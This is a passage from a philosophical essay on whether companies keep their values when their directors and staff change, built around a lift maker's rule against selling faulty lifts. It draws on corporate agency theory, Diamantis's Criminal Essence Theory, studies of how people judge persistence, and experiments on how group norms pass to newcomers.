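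A and B also thought the lifts were fit to sell, so the board is still split two to one on that question. But A and B accepted that the board's findings and the rule settled the matter. The stability of the company's judgement therefore depends less on whether newcomers share their predecessors' opinions than on whether they consider themselves bound by the record.

D and E might leave the lifts in the warehouse. If they leave them there because the old board found a danger to passengers and the rule forbids the sale, the judgement has outlasted most of the people who made it. But they might only be afraid of a lawsuit, or too busy to reopen the matter, so the same choice by several boards in a row would be much better evidence that the judgement has lasted.

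New directors don't have to readopt a rule for it to stay in force. Pettit thinks people can endorse a procedure without voting for it if they choose not to contest it or leave, and everyone knows that they could. This seems right, since no board could vote afresh on everything it inherits. But D cannot endorse the rule on faults in this way if she has never heard of it.

D and E could also propose repealing the rule, arguing that while the new lifts stand in the warehouse, passengers are riding in thirty-year-old ones with worse doors. The board then adopts a new rule that lets the company sell a faulty lift if it is safer than the one it replaces. The company has changed its rule but arguably not its value, since it made the change to protect passengers.

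If D and E argue instead that the company can't afford to be so careful, and the board agrees, the company has given up at least some of its concern for safety. But the company did have a judgement before the vote. The directors treated the rule as the company's position until they voted to change it, and they can tell the engineers who have been applying it what replaced it.

The board can also keep the rule and reopen the finding. This is proper if new tests show that the doors press too gently to hurt anyone. But it is easy to abuse, because the directors can get the sale they want while appearing to respect the rule. It is a good sign if they order the tests without knowing the result and then abide by it. If the board decides that a fault is unlikely whenever it has a large order to fill, the rule no longer protects anyone, even though it is still in the minutes.

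Finally, D and E could sell the lifts without changing the rule or the finding. One such sale would not show that the company has no standing judgement, since a company can act against its own values. If C objects, the engineers protest, and the board recalls the lifts or at least admits that it broke its own rule, the judgement still has some force. If nobody thinks the sale needs explaining, and the next sale goes the same way, the stability objection is right about this company.

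We can't measure the stability of a company's judgement just by counting how often it changes its rules. A company that repeals a rule after a long argument may have taken its earlier judgement more seriously than one that has kept a rule in its handbook for fifty years but ignored it when deciding what to sell.

### A point of view that nobody has to share

New directors inherit a company's commitments as well as its board's minutes. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, use *commitments* to mean a company's settled positions on what is true, what matters and what to do. They argue that these function in a company as beliefs, desires and intentions do in a person. Their example is Acme, a manufacturer of industrial chemicals that is committed to making a profit and protecting the environment. Its directors vote to develop steel additives, preferably in an environmentally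 responsible way. They can reach this decision without caring about steel additives or the environment themselves, as long as they know what Acme is committed to and work out what follows.

Together, such commitments form what the philosopher Carol Rovane calls a *rational point of view*, the beliefs and values from which an agent deliberates. No single person has to hold it. A new director can learn Acme's point of view much as a new judge learns the law, and can reason from it without agreeing with all of it.

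Rovane illustrates this with her own philosophy department at Columbia University, which had to decide what to require of its doctoral students. She would have required only a dissertation, but some of her colleagues wanted foreign languages, logic, history or examinations. If they had voted on each requirement separately, the director of graduate studies could have told students only that a majority had voted for each one, for various reasons. Rovane thinks the members of a department should instead pool everything they consider relevant and work out together what it supports on balance. The department then has reasons of its own, and if those reasons are binding, it must take them into account when it next reviews its requirements.

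On this account, all agents, including human beings, achieve unity only through effort, and they have reason to make that effort because long projects need it. Someone building a house has to keep in mind what they have done and what they still have to do. A lift maker that services its lifts for decades, under many boards, has a similar reason to keep track of what it decided and why. But if new directors never try to reason from the company's commitments, its point of view lapses, even though the company still exists in law. Rovane also says that she is not offering a realistic model of how very large groups decide, and that the less a group resembles her model, the weaker our grounds are for treating it as an agent. Many large companies may therefore have only a patchy point of view.

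Pettit argues that a group's past judgements guide its present ones only if its members, including newcomers, think of them as what *we* hold. Suppose the new directors read in the minutes that the lift maker considers the doors dangerous and that it does not sell dangerous lifts. A historian could read the same minutes and conclude that the company should not sell the lift by its own standards, without having any reason to keep it off the market. D takes over the old judgement when she reads the minutes as a record of what *we* decided, even though she was working for somebody else at the time.

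Much of a company's point of view lies outside the boardroom. Hess (2014), in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, ties a company's commitments to what its members do, regardless of their own preferences. Members don't have to know they are acting on a commitment, as long as they would have acted differently without it. The lift maker's purchasing staff, for example, might order brackets only from suppliers who test them because the order form requires a test certificate, and replacing all three directors would not change the form.

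Junior staff also prepare many of the proposals that reach the board. Björnsson and Hess point out that a board of keen environmentalists could approve a harmful plan because people below them had already discarded the greener options. New directors inherit this screening too, and may not know about it.

The same arrangements can preserve a bad value as well as a good one. If the lift maker had always shipped faulty lifts and quietly paid off injured passengers, its forms, habits and past decisions would help this policy survive a board of reformers. Consistency can also lead directors to vote against their own values. In Björnsson and Hess's example, Acme's concern for the environment may conflict with its other aims, and directors who care about the environment themselves may then vote to abandon that concern because profit is more central to Acme. Stable values in a company are therefore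 not reassuring in themselves. But a person can also be consistently cruel, so this does not show that companies hold no values.

For a moral value to survive a change of board, the new directors have to inherit the reasons for a rule as well as the rule itself. A director who withholds a lift merely to be consistent with the minutes seems to value consistency rather than passengers. Minutes that record only that an earlier board withheld a lift let the new directors copy the decision but not learn from it. If the minutes also record that the doors could break a child's arm, the directors can apply the same concern to a danger their predecessors never imagined, such as faulty software that lets the lift move while its doors are open.

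### People change their values too

We do not usually say that people lack values just because they might one day give them up. Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015) compare groups with individuals in a similar way in *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*. They defend *parity*, the claim that groups that are agents can have the same kinds of obligation as individuals, and that these obligations are no weaker or stronger because a group bears them. For each apparent difference between groups and individuals, they ask whether some individuals are in the same position as groups. If so, the difference does not come from being a group.

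Collins and Lawford-Smith argue that a group keeps the beliefs, aims and decisions its past members formed through its procedures until it uses those procedures to replace them. They compare such a replacement to a person changing her mind, which doesn't make her someone else. This is their reply to the objection that groups, unlike individuals, change too much for their old promises to bind them.

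Collins and Lawford-Smith also doubt both that people can choose their deepest aims and that a group, by contrast, is stuck with the purpose its founders gave it. Many things other than free choice shape what people care about, and their attitudes often become fixed over time. Companies sometimes replace old products with new ones, or start to take their effect on the environment seriously. Collins and Lawford-Smith say that such a change is a genuine choice by the group if the group makes it through its own decision-making procedure.

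This is a good answer to the complaint that a new board can always repeal the rule on faults, since an honest person can always start lying too. The relevant questions are how often such changes happen and what it takes to make them.

Parity does not settle that, however. Collins and Lawford-Smith accept that groups may fail to meet the conditions for some obligations more often than individuals do. This difference of degree doesn't affect their argument, because they are asking whether anything about groups as such rules out an obligation. But the stability reading is about degree. If companies typically kept their values for six years and people kept theirs for sixty, parity might still hold, but we would have much less reason to say that companies hold values.

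People do have some advantages over companies here. A woman who gives up pacifism remembers being a pacifist, and probably still finds her old arguments somewhat persuasive. D and E never held the view they are asked to respect, and know about it only from C and the files. Pettit accepts that a group has no memory of its own and relies on its members' memories. A company's values are also easier to change on purpose than a person's. Shareholders who dislike the rule on faults can replace cautious directors with bolder ones, but nobody can replace part of a person's mind in this way.

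Companies have advantages too. Their minutes record past decisions, whereas a person may sincerely misremember what she used to believe. Directors also tend to arrive one or two at a time, so most newcomers join colleagues who can explain why a rule exists. Hess thinks new chief executives and senior managers usually change things gradually, after "an enormous amount of negotiation" with the company's existing commitments. Only studies of real companies can show how often this happens.

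### When the whole board changes at once

Suppose a rival buys the lift maker and replaces all three directors with its own people. The new board repeals the rule the same day without reading the file on the doors. Has the lift maker changed its mind about safety?

By Collins and Lawford-Smith's standard, the new judgement apparently counts as the company's own, since the new directors used the board's procedure. But the standard is undemanding. A group's procedure must process reasons differently from any one member deciding for herself, but Collins and Lawford-Smith even mention dictatorship as one possible decision rule. The procedure can start from the members' views, the group's earlier decisions or both, so one that never takes the old judgement into account could qualify. They do distinguish gradual changes of membership from abrupt and complete ones, but this won't help much with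 a takeover that replaces the board and keeps the workforce.

Hess takes the stricter view that a belief imposed on a company in violation of its own commitments is not the company's belief, and compares the imposition to brainwashing or hypnosis. This fits the afternoon takeover well, because the new owner gave the lift maker no reason to think differently about the doors and removed the people who would have weighed such reasons.

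The later paper seems to disagree. Björnsson and Hess accept that a commitment can belong to a company even if it arose because some members abused the system to further their own interests, as long as the commitment can guide what the company does. We can reconcile the two views by distinguishing between having a commitment and arriving at it freely. A man under hypnosis may really want to sell his house, and may act on that desire, but his friends would not treat it as his considered opinion. Björnsson and Hess apply a similar test to responsibility. Following the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji, they ask whether an agent acquired its attitudes in a way that totally bypassed its normal capacity to deliberate.

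The new owner could object that nothing was bypassed, since shareholders' power to replace directors is as much a part of the company's structure as the board's right to vote. Hess could answer that the new owner is not yet a member, because members are people whose actions consistently shape the company's point of view and are shaped by it. But D and E, who joined in the ordinary way, were not members in this sense on their first day either.

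A better test is how the newcomers reach their decision. D and E have to argue with C, who knows the history of the doors, whereas the people who took over in an afternoon didn't argue with anyone. If they had studied the file, listened to the engineers and then repealed the rule, the company could have changed its mind despite the takeover. If ordinary successors arrive one at a time over five years but never ask why the rule exists, their repeal may be almost as much of an imposition.

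### When a change of value is the company's own

If this is right, a change of value is the company's own only if it comes through a process by which the company normally forms its commitments. The process need not be a vote. Björnsson and Hess allow that commitments can grow out of gradual shifts in what members do, and people's values also drift without any decision. Suppose that each year the lift maker's engineers become a little more willing to call a fault unlikely, until the rule blocks almost nothing. This could count as a change in the company's own judgement if, for example, the board receives the test figures and could notice and correct the trend. If nobody is in a position to notice, the drift is not a change in the company's own judgement.

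The board must also know that it is abandoning a commitment, or it hasn't changed its mind. Someone with a say in the decision has to know the reasons for the old rule and have some answer to them. The answer may be a poor one, since people change their values for poor reasons too.

The change should also make sense given what else the company still believes and values. When the lift maker replaces its rule because older lifts are more dangerous, it relies on its existing concern for passengers. Even if it gives up safety for profit, it may be relying on a commitment to profit that it has always had. But if a new board threw out every commitment on the same day, the company would have none left to give it a reason for changing its mind.

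Finally, staff must act on the new commitment, and later boards must accept that they have to either follow it or explain why they are abandoning it. This can happen even if the change began as an imposition. Ten years after the takeover, the lift maker's engineers may base their arguments on the new policy, and its directors may have weighed the policy against complaints from passengers and chosen to keep it. By then the policy is the company's own, much as someone brought up in a religion may come to hold it for her own reasons. But if staff and later boards never adopt the new policy in this way, and nobody applies the old rule any more, the lift maker has lost one value without gaining another.

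## If a company's values change, is it still the same company?

If the lift maker's staff and later boards come to accept the policy that a new owner imposed, it seems natural to say that the company has replaced one value with another. The identity reading of the continuity objection rejects this description because it denies that the company with the new policy is the company that had the old one.

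Being the same company at two dates is different from being similar at those dates. Identical twins are very similar, but they are two people. A woman of eighty is the same person she was as a baby, though she has little in common with that baby. So we can't decide whether the lift maker is still the same company just by measuring how much it has changed.

### Ships, mergers and spin-offs

Plutarch recorded an ancient puzzle about the ship of the Greek hero Theseus. After each voyage, his crew replace any worn planks, sails and ropes, until nothing of the original remains. An admirer collects the discarded parts and puts them back together as a second ship. The repaired ship has some claim to be the one Theseus first sailed, since no single replacement seems to make it a different ship. The reassembled ship also has some claim, since it is made of the original parts. They can't both be the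 original, because they are two separate ships.

A company replaces its directors and employees much as a crew replaces a ship's planks. But if the lift maker's retired directors and engineers founded a new firm together, hardly anyone would think they had rebuilt the old one. An injured passenger would still sue the company they had left. So a company seems to depend even less on its original parts than a ship does.

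Mergers and spin-offs are harder cases. In his article *Successor Identity*, the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis imagines Dr Jekyll splitting into two bodies after the murder of Sir Danvers Carew. Most people would want to know which body had inherited Mr Hyde's mind before they punished either. If Hyde instead fused with an innocent bystander, they would ask how much of each was left. Human beings don't split or fuse, but companies often do. By one account, the accounting firm Andersen tried to persuade the US government to let it spin off its Houston office, so that prosecutors could charge that office for shredding documents about the energy company Enron and spare the rest of the firm. The government insisted that the whole firm was responsible.

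Suppose the lift maker merges with an escalator maker as equals. If each is identical to the combined company, they must be identical to each other, but they were two companies before the merger. It seems arbitrary to say that only one of them survived a merger of equals. The combined company also has both workforces and owes both companies' debts, which counts against saying that neither survived. A spin-off raises the same problem in reverse, because two later companies may have an equal claim to be the original.

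Some philosophers avoid the contradiction by adopting *four-dimensionalism*, the view that things extend through time much as roads extend through space. Two roads from different towns can share a stretch without being the same road. In the same way, the lift maker and the escalator maker may be two companies that share their later years, and two companies separated by a spin-off shared their early years. Diamantis adds that the combined company existed all along, in two parts that later joined. After the merger, three companies may therefore share one head office, which is a strange but consistent way to count them.

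Four-dimensionalism explains how a company could survive a merger, but it doesn't establish whether a particular company did. For that, we need to know what connects the lift maker of thirty years ago to one of today's companies rather than another.

### The trait that caused the crime

Criminal courts cannot avoid this question, because it is unjust to punish one person for another's crime. They can usually identify a human being by fingerprints, face or DNA. Diamantis (2022), in *Corporate Identity*, takes American law's simple rule for companies to imply that a company survives almost anything short of dissolution. It remains liable for its crimes even if it changes its owners, its managers or its compliance programme (its internal system for preventing and detecting crime). After a merger, the combined company is liable for the crimes of both predecessors. After a spin-off, prosecutors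 can probably pursue either company or both.

Diamantis thinks that this rule sometimes punishes one company for what another did. He proposes an alternative, which he calls *Criminal Essence Theory*. Diamantis (2019), in *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law*, argues for it roughly as follows:

1. A thing can lose its accidental traits and still exist, but it cannot lose its essential ones.
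2. Nobody can directly observe which traits of a company are essential, so a theory should start from what ordinary people think. (Diamantis distrusts his own intuitions, after years of working on corporate crime.)
3. People tend to treat a trait as essential if it lies deep, causes the thing's behaviour, and is good or bad rather than neutral.
4. In a criminal trial, the trait that best fits this description is whatever feature of the company caused the crime. This is the company's *criminal essence*.
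5. So a present-day company is the past offender if and only if it retains that trait, and there is causal continuity between the trait then and the trait now.

Without the causal condition in step 5, a rival that happened to have the same bad trait would be guilty of the lift maker's crimes.

Suppose the lift maker forged safety certificates because it paid its sales staff for every lift they shipped and let them fill in the certificates themselves. A court would first identify these arrangements as the cause, then check whether the companies that exist today still have them.

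| What happens after the forgery | Who is liable under US criminal law? | Who is the offender on Diamantis's theory? |
|---|---|---|
| New executives arrive but keep the arrangements | The lift maker | The lift maker |
| The same executives stay, but they change how the company pays its staff and have engineers check every certificate | The lift maker | No company that still exists |
| The company spins off its sales division, which takes the arrangements with it | Probably both companies | The new company only |
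| The company merges with an escalator maker, whose strict checks replace its own | The combined company | No company that still exists |

The results would depend on the details. Replacing staff wholesale might help to change the culture, both companies might keep the arrangements after a spin-off, or the lift maker's bad habits might spread to its partner after a merger.

Diamantis offers this as a theory of criminal liability and accepts that other areas of law may need a different one. The theory extends naturally to values, since a readiness to put sales before safety is the kind of trait that leads to forged certificates. But it has trouble even with crime. Suppose that in the same year, the lift maker also cheated on its taxes because its finance department was lax, and that it later reformed only the sales department. The theory then implies that today's company is identical to the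 tax cheat but not to the forger, even though the two were one company when it committed the crimes.

Mergers seemed to produce the same kind of contradiction. A four-dimensionalist could say that two companies shared the lift maker's premises that year, one for each vice, but then every company with several vices would be several companies. It seems better to read Diamantis's theory as an account of when a company should still answer for a crime, not when it is the same company.

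His suggestion that identity might come in degrees supports the same conclusion. He imagines a bank that failed to report large cash transactions because it trained its tellers badly, its branches didn't share information, and its compliance staff took money laundering lightly. If the bank fixes some of these defects during a reorganisation, it might inherit only part of the liability. Partial responsibility for a crime makes sense, but it is much harder to see how a company could be partly the same company.

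### The school that changed its teaching

For step 3, Diamantis relies on experiments about how people judge whether something survives a change. In *Normative judgments and individual essence*, De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues (2015) began with five invented examples: a nation, a university, a conference, a rock band and a scientific paper. They told some participants that the thing had improved and others that it had got worse. Among the 234 people whose answers they analysed, those told it had got worse agreed more strongly that it was no longer the same thing, averaging 5.67 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.99 for those told it had improved.

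Whether people see a change as an improvement depends on their values. In a second study, 244 people considered a conference and a scout club that became either more liberal or more conservative. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to think that the group had lost its identity when it became more liberal, and liberals were more likely to think so when it became more conservative. The correlations were modest, about 0.25 in each direction.

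The experiment that matters most to Diamantis involved 640 people and a fictional school in Nazi Germany, the Iserlohn Institute, which taught ordinary academic subjects and Nazi ideology. Half the participants read that the school's "real essence" was academic and that the Nazi courses were a veneer, and the other half read the reverse. A new rector then abolished one kind of course and kept the other. The table shows how strongly participants agreed, on average, that the school was no longer the same institute, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

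| | The school drops its Nazi courses | The school drops its academic courses |
|---|---|---|
| Its essence was academic | 4.45 | 6.00 |
| Its essence was Nazi | 5.46 | 4.04 |

When people believed the school was bad at heart, they thought improving it did more to end its identity than making it worse did. Diamantis infers that they would also think a criminal company stops existing once it loses the trait that made it criminal.

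However, the first experiment suggests that people usually assume a thing is good at heart, so they think improvement disrupts its identity less than decline does. The pattern reversed only when De Freitas and colleagues told people outright that the school had a bad essence. People who heard only that a company had committed a crime and then reformed might think it had become more truly itself. Diamantis admits that nobody had tested business corporations this way, and that people may not give companies the benefit of the doubt they give bands and nations.

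Diamantis also reports that neutral changes, such as a turnover in administration, did not have the same effect. But the school got a new rector in all four versions of the story, so the rector's arrival can't explain the differences between them. For the same reason, the study did not measure what people think when only the leader changes, which is the most important comparison for the continuity objection.

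### Values or purpose?

Rose, Schaffer and Tobia argue instead, in *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*, that people judge whether a thing has survived by whether it still serves its purpose. On their account, whether a change is good or bad matters only because people tend to assume that things have good purposes, so they see improvement as continuing to serve that purpose.

To separate the two explanations, they gave the story of the Iserlohn Institute new endings. In one, the rector closed the school and turned it into an organisation that helped Jews and hindered the genocide, a moral improvement that ended the teaching. In another, he turned it into a centre for chemical weapons research. In the remaining versions, it stayed a school but became morally better or worse. The 293 people in the analysis rated whether the old institute still existed, and this time higher numbers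 meant that it did. The average was 4.24 when the institute went on teaching and 2.75 when it stopped. Whether the change was morally good or bad made less difference, with an average of 3.83 for improvements and 3.15 for declines.

A further study, with 203 people, used an algorithm to find the pattern of causes that best fitted their answers. In the resulting model, only people's views about the school's purpose directly affected whether they thought it had survived. Their moral opinion of the school mattered only through its effect on those views. Purpose was also the only direct cause in the models for a band, a scientific paper and a gardening tool.

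Rose and colleagues provide good evidence that purpose matters, because they varied it deliberately. But turning a school into a weapons laboratory also changes its daily work and probably its staff, so some of the effect may come from the size of the change. Their measure of purpose is also close to the judgment it was supposed to explain, which was whether the institute was still the same one. They asked whether the rector's decision fitted the institution's "true purpose", and someone who had already decided that the old institute was gone might well say no for that reason.

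If a company's identity depends on its purpose, it can change its values without becoming a different company. The lift maker could repeal its rule on faults and still be the same company, because it would still make lifts. But if people describe its purpose as carrying passengers *safely* between floors, abandoning safety would also mean abandoning part of that purpose, and the two explanations would lead to the same answer.

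Two of the three researchers think that philosophers should ignore popular judgements about what survives, because a superstitious belief that everything has a purpose distorts those judgements. If they are right, the experiments show how people think about companies but not when a company survives. Diamantis can partly defend relying on popular judgements, since he believes that criminal law loses legitimacy when it departs too far from what ordinary people think is just. That may be a good reason for a court to consult popular opinion, but it doesn't give philosophers a reason to rely on it when deciding whether the lift maker still exists.

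### If reform makes a new company

If a company's values were essential to it, no company could change them. A lift maker that stopped caring about safety would cease to exist, and a different company would take over its name, factory and debts. This would defeat the stability reading of the objection too easily. Every company would keep its essential values for as long as it existed, but only because we had decided to call it a different company as soon as it lost them.

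If a company became a different company whenever its values changed, it could never apologise for a wrong after losing the trait that led to it. Yet people usually want an apology from a wrongdoer who has changed. When Mitsubishi's executives apologised to James Murphy, he had good reason to doubt them if the company still had the trait that had led it to force prisoners to work in its mine. But if it had lost that trait, the company that wronged him no longer existed, and the executives were apologising for a different one.

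Diamantis recognises that his theory lets a company escape punishment by reforming. One of his replies is that people already treat reform in a similar way. Someone accused of an old wrong may say "I'm a different person now", meaning that they no longer have the motives they had then, and we often give this some weight. But the speaker is still talking about their own past, and we would usually expect them to apologise for it. Diamantis himself says that such reform can *mitigate* a person's responsibility, which supports a lighter punishment but not the claim that somebody else committed the wrong.

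He also points out that courts can still punish the guilty individuals, and that innocent shareholders and employees suffer much of the harm when a court punishes a company. But he accepts that a company can sometimes commit a crime even though no individual in it has. If that company reformed, nobody would be punished.

Other replies concern incentives. At present, a company may avoid investigating itself because it would be punished for any crimes it uncovered. If reform removed this liability, the company would have a strong reason to find and correct its faults. Jennings argues in *The Market for Corporate Criminals* that companies with a criminal past may also be hard to sell, because a buyer risks ruinous punishment for their crimes and cannot pass the cost back to the seller.

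A cynical company might commit a profitable crime, reform at once and keep the proceeds. Diamantis replies that it could do this only once, because to stop being the offender it would have to lose the trait that led it to play the trick. But one crime can be very profitable, and the same investors could repeat the trick with a new company. He adds that the state could impose harsher penalties on offenders it catches before they reform, and that companies would still have to compensate their victims.

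These arguments give the state reasons to be lenient with companies that have truly reformed, but it can be lenient without pretending they are innocent. A judge could find the lift maker guilty of the forgery and impose no fine because it has put things right. Diamantis considers an arrangement like this and objects that the trial itself is expensive and that a conviction can ruin a company, for example by barring it from government contracts. If so, prosecutors may have good reason not to charge a reformed company, or legislators may have good reason to soften the consequences of a conviction. Even then, the lift maker could truthfully say that it forged the certificates and is ashamed of it.

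### Is character what lasts?

Diamantis has also argued that companies have characters, which may be more lasting than the judgements of a board. *The Law's Missing Account of Corporate Character* (Diamantis, 2019) defines a character trait as a stable disposition to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. An honest person can tell a lie under stress and still be honest, having acted out of character. Diamantis thinks the same is true of companies.

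Diamantis returns to the idea in the chapter *Corporate Virtue and Vice*. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Diamantis on Corporate Virtue and Vice* (2026), he distinguishes what companies do, such as telling lies, from the deeper structures behind their behaviour, which can make a company dishonest. In his view, whether a trait is a virtue depends on the company's purpose and on the internal mechanisms that reliably achieve or thwart it.

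A company's character and judgement can each change without the other. If the lift maker relaxes its rule on faults so that more of the dangerous old lifts are replaced, its judgement changes, but its character may not. If it keeps the rule in its minutes while its engineers learn to call every fault unlikely, its official judgement stays the same, but its character has become worse. In both cases, character is the better guide to whether the company still values safety.

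Business ethicists Matthew Caulfield and William Laufer doubt that companies have characters at all. In *Assessing Corporate Character as a Basis for Criminal Sentencing*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they respond to an earlier article in which Diamantis proposed that courts should reform criminal companies instead of fining them. They ask whether corporate character is only a metaphor borrowed from human beings, and they worry that companies would adopt cosmetic programmes just to protect themselves from liability. The same danger applies to Criminal Essence Theory, since a company would have a strong reason to look as if it had lost its criminal essence.

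Diamantis answers the charge of metaphor by arguing that character is a pattern in what an agent does in different circumstances. He thinks this is no more mysterious than a stop sign, which is an arrangement of familiar things (red metal, eight sides, four white letters). His answer works only if companies are agents, which critics like Manuel Velasquez deny. But anyone who already accepts that companies act has no additional reason to deny that they have characters.

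In *Corporate Vice*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins explains how such a trait could outlast a company's staff. She describes a company where one employee is forgetful at work, another is miserly and a third is selfish. Together with the company's procedures, these faults can make the company callous, although none of the three is callous. At the lift maker, a clerk might lose passengers' complaints, an accountant might refuse to pay for investigations, and a manager might ignore accidents outside her department. If three people with other faults replaced them, injured passengers might still never get a reply, because the company had never made it anyone's job to write one. Collins compares a company's structure to a recipe for how its members must relate to each other, and says the structure stays the same when the people, including the chief executive, change.

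Collins also criticises Diamantis for treating character as only a tendency to behave. A lift's automatic brake has a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, but it doesn't value anyone's safety. For a company's character to include the moral value of protecting passengers, the company must be disposed to treat danger to them as a reason to act, which involves making certain judgements and acting on those judgements. An account of corporate values therefore still needs judgement, while character explains how a company can keep a value even when its particular judgements change.

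But the lift maker's identity over time cannot depend on its character, since that would bring back the problems about reform and guilt. A cruel person can become kind without becoming someone else, and a company's character can change in the same way. Causal continuity, which Diamantis already requires, is a more promising basis for identity if we don't also require a particular trait to survive. Each board of the lift maker takes over its powers, debts and unfinished business from the board before, and the company continues as long as this chain does. On this view, the company can survive a complete change of directors or a change of values.

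If a lift maker merges with another company and the combined company continues both equally, there may be no good answer to whether the lift maker still exists. Passengers could still find out whether the combined company holds back lifts with cracked brackets, and whether it does so because the lift maker's old rule against shipping them spread to the rest of the business.

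## What happens to a company's conduct when its people are replaced?

We need evidence about how habits spread and survive to judge whether a merged company is likely to keep the lift maker's old rule on faults. The continuity objection depends on the same kind of evidence. Its second step is that new leaders may judge differently from the people they replace, but this matters only if the company's conduct then changes too. In the 1960s, psychologists began to study the problem on a small scale. They started a habit in a laboratory group, replaced the members one at a time, and watched what happened to the habit.

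### A habit that outlived its founders

The experiments use an illusion in which a small stationary light seems to move in a completely dark room. People disagree about how far it moves, and since nobody can check, they tend to rely on one another's estimates.

In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell put accomplices into groups of two to four people who were estimating how far a light had moved. The accomplices said 15 or 16 inches, whereas groups without accomplices usually settled on about 4. After each round of estimates, a newcomer who didn't know about the trick replaced one accomplice. Once all the accomplices had gone, a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member each time. The exaggeration survived several more replacements, but it shrank towards the usual estimate in every version of the experiment, and starting with more accomplices made little clear difference. Jacobs and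 Campbell thought that each newcomer's estimates settled slightly closer to what he saw for himself than those of the people he learned from, and that he then passed this smaller exaggeration on to the next newcomer.

MacNeil and Sherif argued in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* that this norm had been unusually fragile. When people judge the light without accomplices, their estimates spread over about seven inches, so a group that always answers 15 or 16 seems odd. They therefore told their accomplices to vary their answers over a seven-inch range, centred on 12 inches in some groups and 18 in others. Each group had four members, three of them accomplices at the start. One member was replaced after every 30 judgements, until there had been eight generations without any accomplices. Groups that had never had an accomplice averaged between 3.8 and 6.0 inches.

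| Generation | Groups started at 12 inches: average estimate | Share within the founders' range | Groups started at 18 inches: average estimate | Share within the founders' range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last with an accomplice | 11.8 inches | 97% | 16.9 inches | 79% |
| 1st without | 11.2 | 91% | 15.9 | 63% |
| 2nd | 10.6 | 83% | 13.1 | 28% |
| 4th | 9.9 | 72% | 8.2 | 5% |
| 6th | 8.2 | 37% | 7.0 | 1% |
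| 8th | 7.3 | 27% | 6.5 | 2% |

By the fourth generation without accomplices, no one in the groups had ever sat with one, but the groups that started at 12 inches still gave an average estimate about twice as high as people who had never been exposed to the norm. After that, the habit faded. Measured against a natural estimate of 4.7 inches, the remaining exaggeration shrank by about 12% per generation in these groups and by about 23% in the groups that started at 18 inches.

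MacNeil and Sherif replaced a quarter of the group in each generation. Large American companies appoint new independent directors at a rate of about 7% a year. At that rate, a board would take about three and a half years to replace a quarter of its members, and nearly thirty years to go through eight such generations. These figures are not a sound basis for forecasting how long a board will keep a rule, because the researchers ran each condition only twice, and their participants were teenage boys who had no stake in the answer.

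A third experiment, which MacNeil and Sherif describe, used a more demanding task. In 1971, Karl Weick and David Gilfillan gave groups of three a target number. Without talking, each member had to give a number from 0 to 10 so that the three numbers added up to the target. At least 25 procedures worked, and the researchers taught some groups an easy one and others a complicated one. They then replaced the members one by one for eleven generations. The groups taught a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. The groups taught an easy procedure kept it to the end, even though other procedures were just as easy.

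So a group can keep an arbitrary habit through several complete changes of membership if its members lose nothing by keeping it. The lift maker's rule on faults is less secure, because it sometimes loses the company a sale. However, the light experiments also show that a habit drifts towards whatever newcomers would have done without it. If most engineers would refuse to sell a lift with a cracked bracket anyway, turnover gives them little reason to abandon the rule. A much stricter rule, which blocked a sale over a one-in-a-million risk, would be more likely to drift, as the exaggerated estimates did.

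Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the US Army addressed officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" Old soldiers at first had some success teaching this custom to new conscripts, but a year into the war only a few old-timers still followed it. MacNeil and Sherif attribute this partly to the number of newcomers and partly to the custom making little sense to them, since civilians did not talk like that and many of the conscripts could hope to become officers themselves.

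Moral norms may also worsen more easily than they improve. *The cultural transmission of cooperative norms* cites evidence that people adopt selfish norms more readily than cooperative ones. In one experiment, participants decided how much to contribute to a shared fund, then learned that others had behaved either better or worse than they had. They responded more when others had behaved worse, perhaps because they then felt free to be selfish. If newcomers to a company react in the same way, a careless colleague may influence them more than a careful one.

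The light experiments also bear on the ownership reading. A fourth-generation group's estimate of nearly 10 inches came from people its members had never met. On their own, the members would probably have said about 5 inches. Unlike the group members in Pettit's argument from the record, they didn't have to be consistent with a past decision. But they reported the estimates as their own, so the experiments show how a group can shape its members' judgements. They don't show that a group can have a judgement its members don't share.

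### What an organisation adds

In 1977, the sociologist Lynne Zucker used the same illusion to test whether people hold on to a norm more firmly when it seems to belong to an organisation. Her experiment had three versions, all with the same task. In the first, she told participants only that another person would be judging the light with them. In the second, she told them that they were working in a model organisation. In the third, she also gave the more experienced person an official position, light operator.

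The more official the setting, the more faithfully people passed on the norm, the better they maintained it, and the more they resisted a later attempt to change it. Zucker (1987), in *Institutional Theories of Organization*, concludes more generally that people easily pass on practices of this kind to newcomers and keep them up for long periods without further justification. The setting may have mattered because participants treated another person's estimate as an opinion, but the light operator's estimate as the way to do the job. This supports Peter French's emphasis on roles, since a position can give authority to whoever holds it.

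Zucker says a routine is harder to change when a company has written it into formal rules, followed it for a long time, and connected it to other routines. The lift maker's order form for brackets meets all three conditions if it has required a test certificate for twenty years and also determines what the accounts department may pay for. A new purchasing manager who wanted to drop the certificate would have to persuade the accountants too.

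Zucker also argues that punishing people who depart from a practice can weaken it, because everyone is reminded that they could do something else. This claim is more speculative, and it isn't enough reason for a company to give up discipline. But it suggests that if the lift maker has to threaten its engineers to make them check brackets, checking has not become a settled habit.

This kind of stability may not reflect moral values. Like directors who inherit a rule without its reasons, staff who demand certificates out of habit may lose sight of the passengers the certificates were meant to protect.

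### Why high turnover need not weaken a culture

Laboratory groups have three or four members, and the experimenter decides who joins and who leaves. Companies choose their recruits, train them, and lose some kinds of people faster than others. The organisation theorists Harrison and Carroll included all of this in a formal model, first published in 1991, and explored it by computer simulation. The model has three parts:

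- **Hiring.** Recruits arrive with different degrees of sympathy for the culture that management wants, and a selective company picks the more sympathetic ones.
- **Socialisation.** Managers and colleagues influence what people think, and they influence newcomers more than veterans.
- **Turnover.** People leave, and those who fit in badly are more likely to go.

In such a model, a culture can remain stable even when many people leave each year, because those who leave are often the ones who shared it least, and their replacements are at the stage when training affects them most.

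A much simpler calculation shows why training matters. Suppose all hundred of the lift maker's engineers check brackets carefully. Each year some leave at random, and half of their replacements are already careful. By the end of the year, half of those who are not have become careful through training and their colleagues' example.

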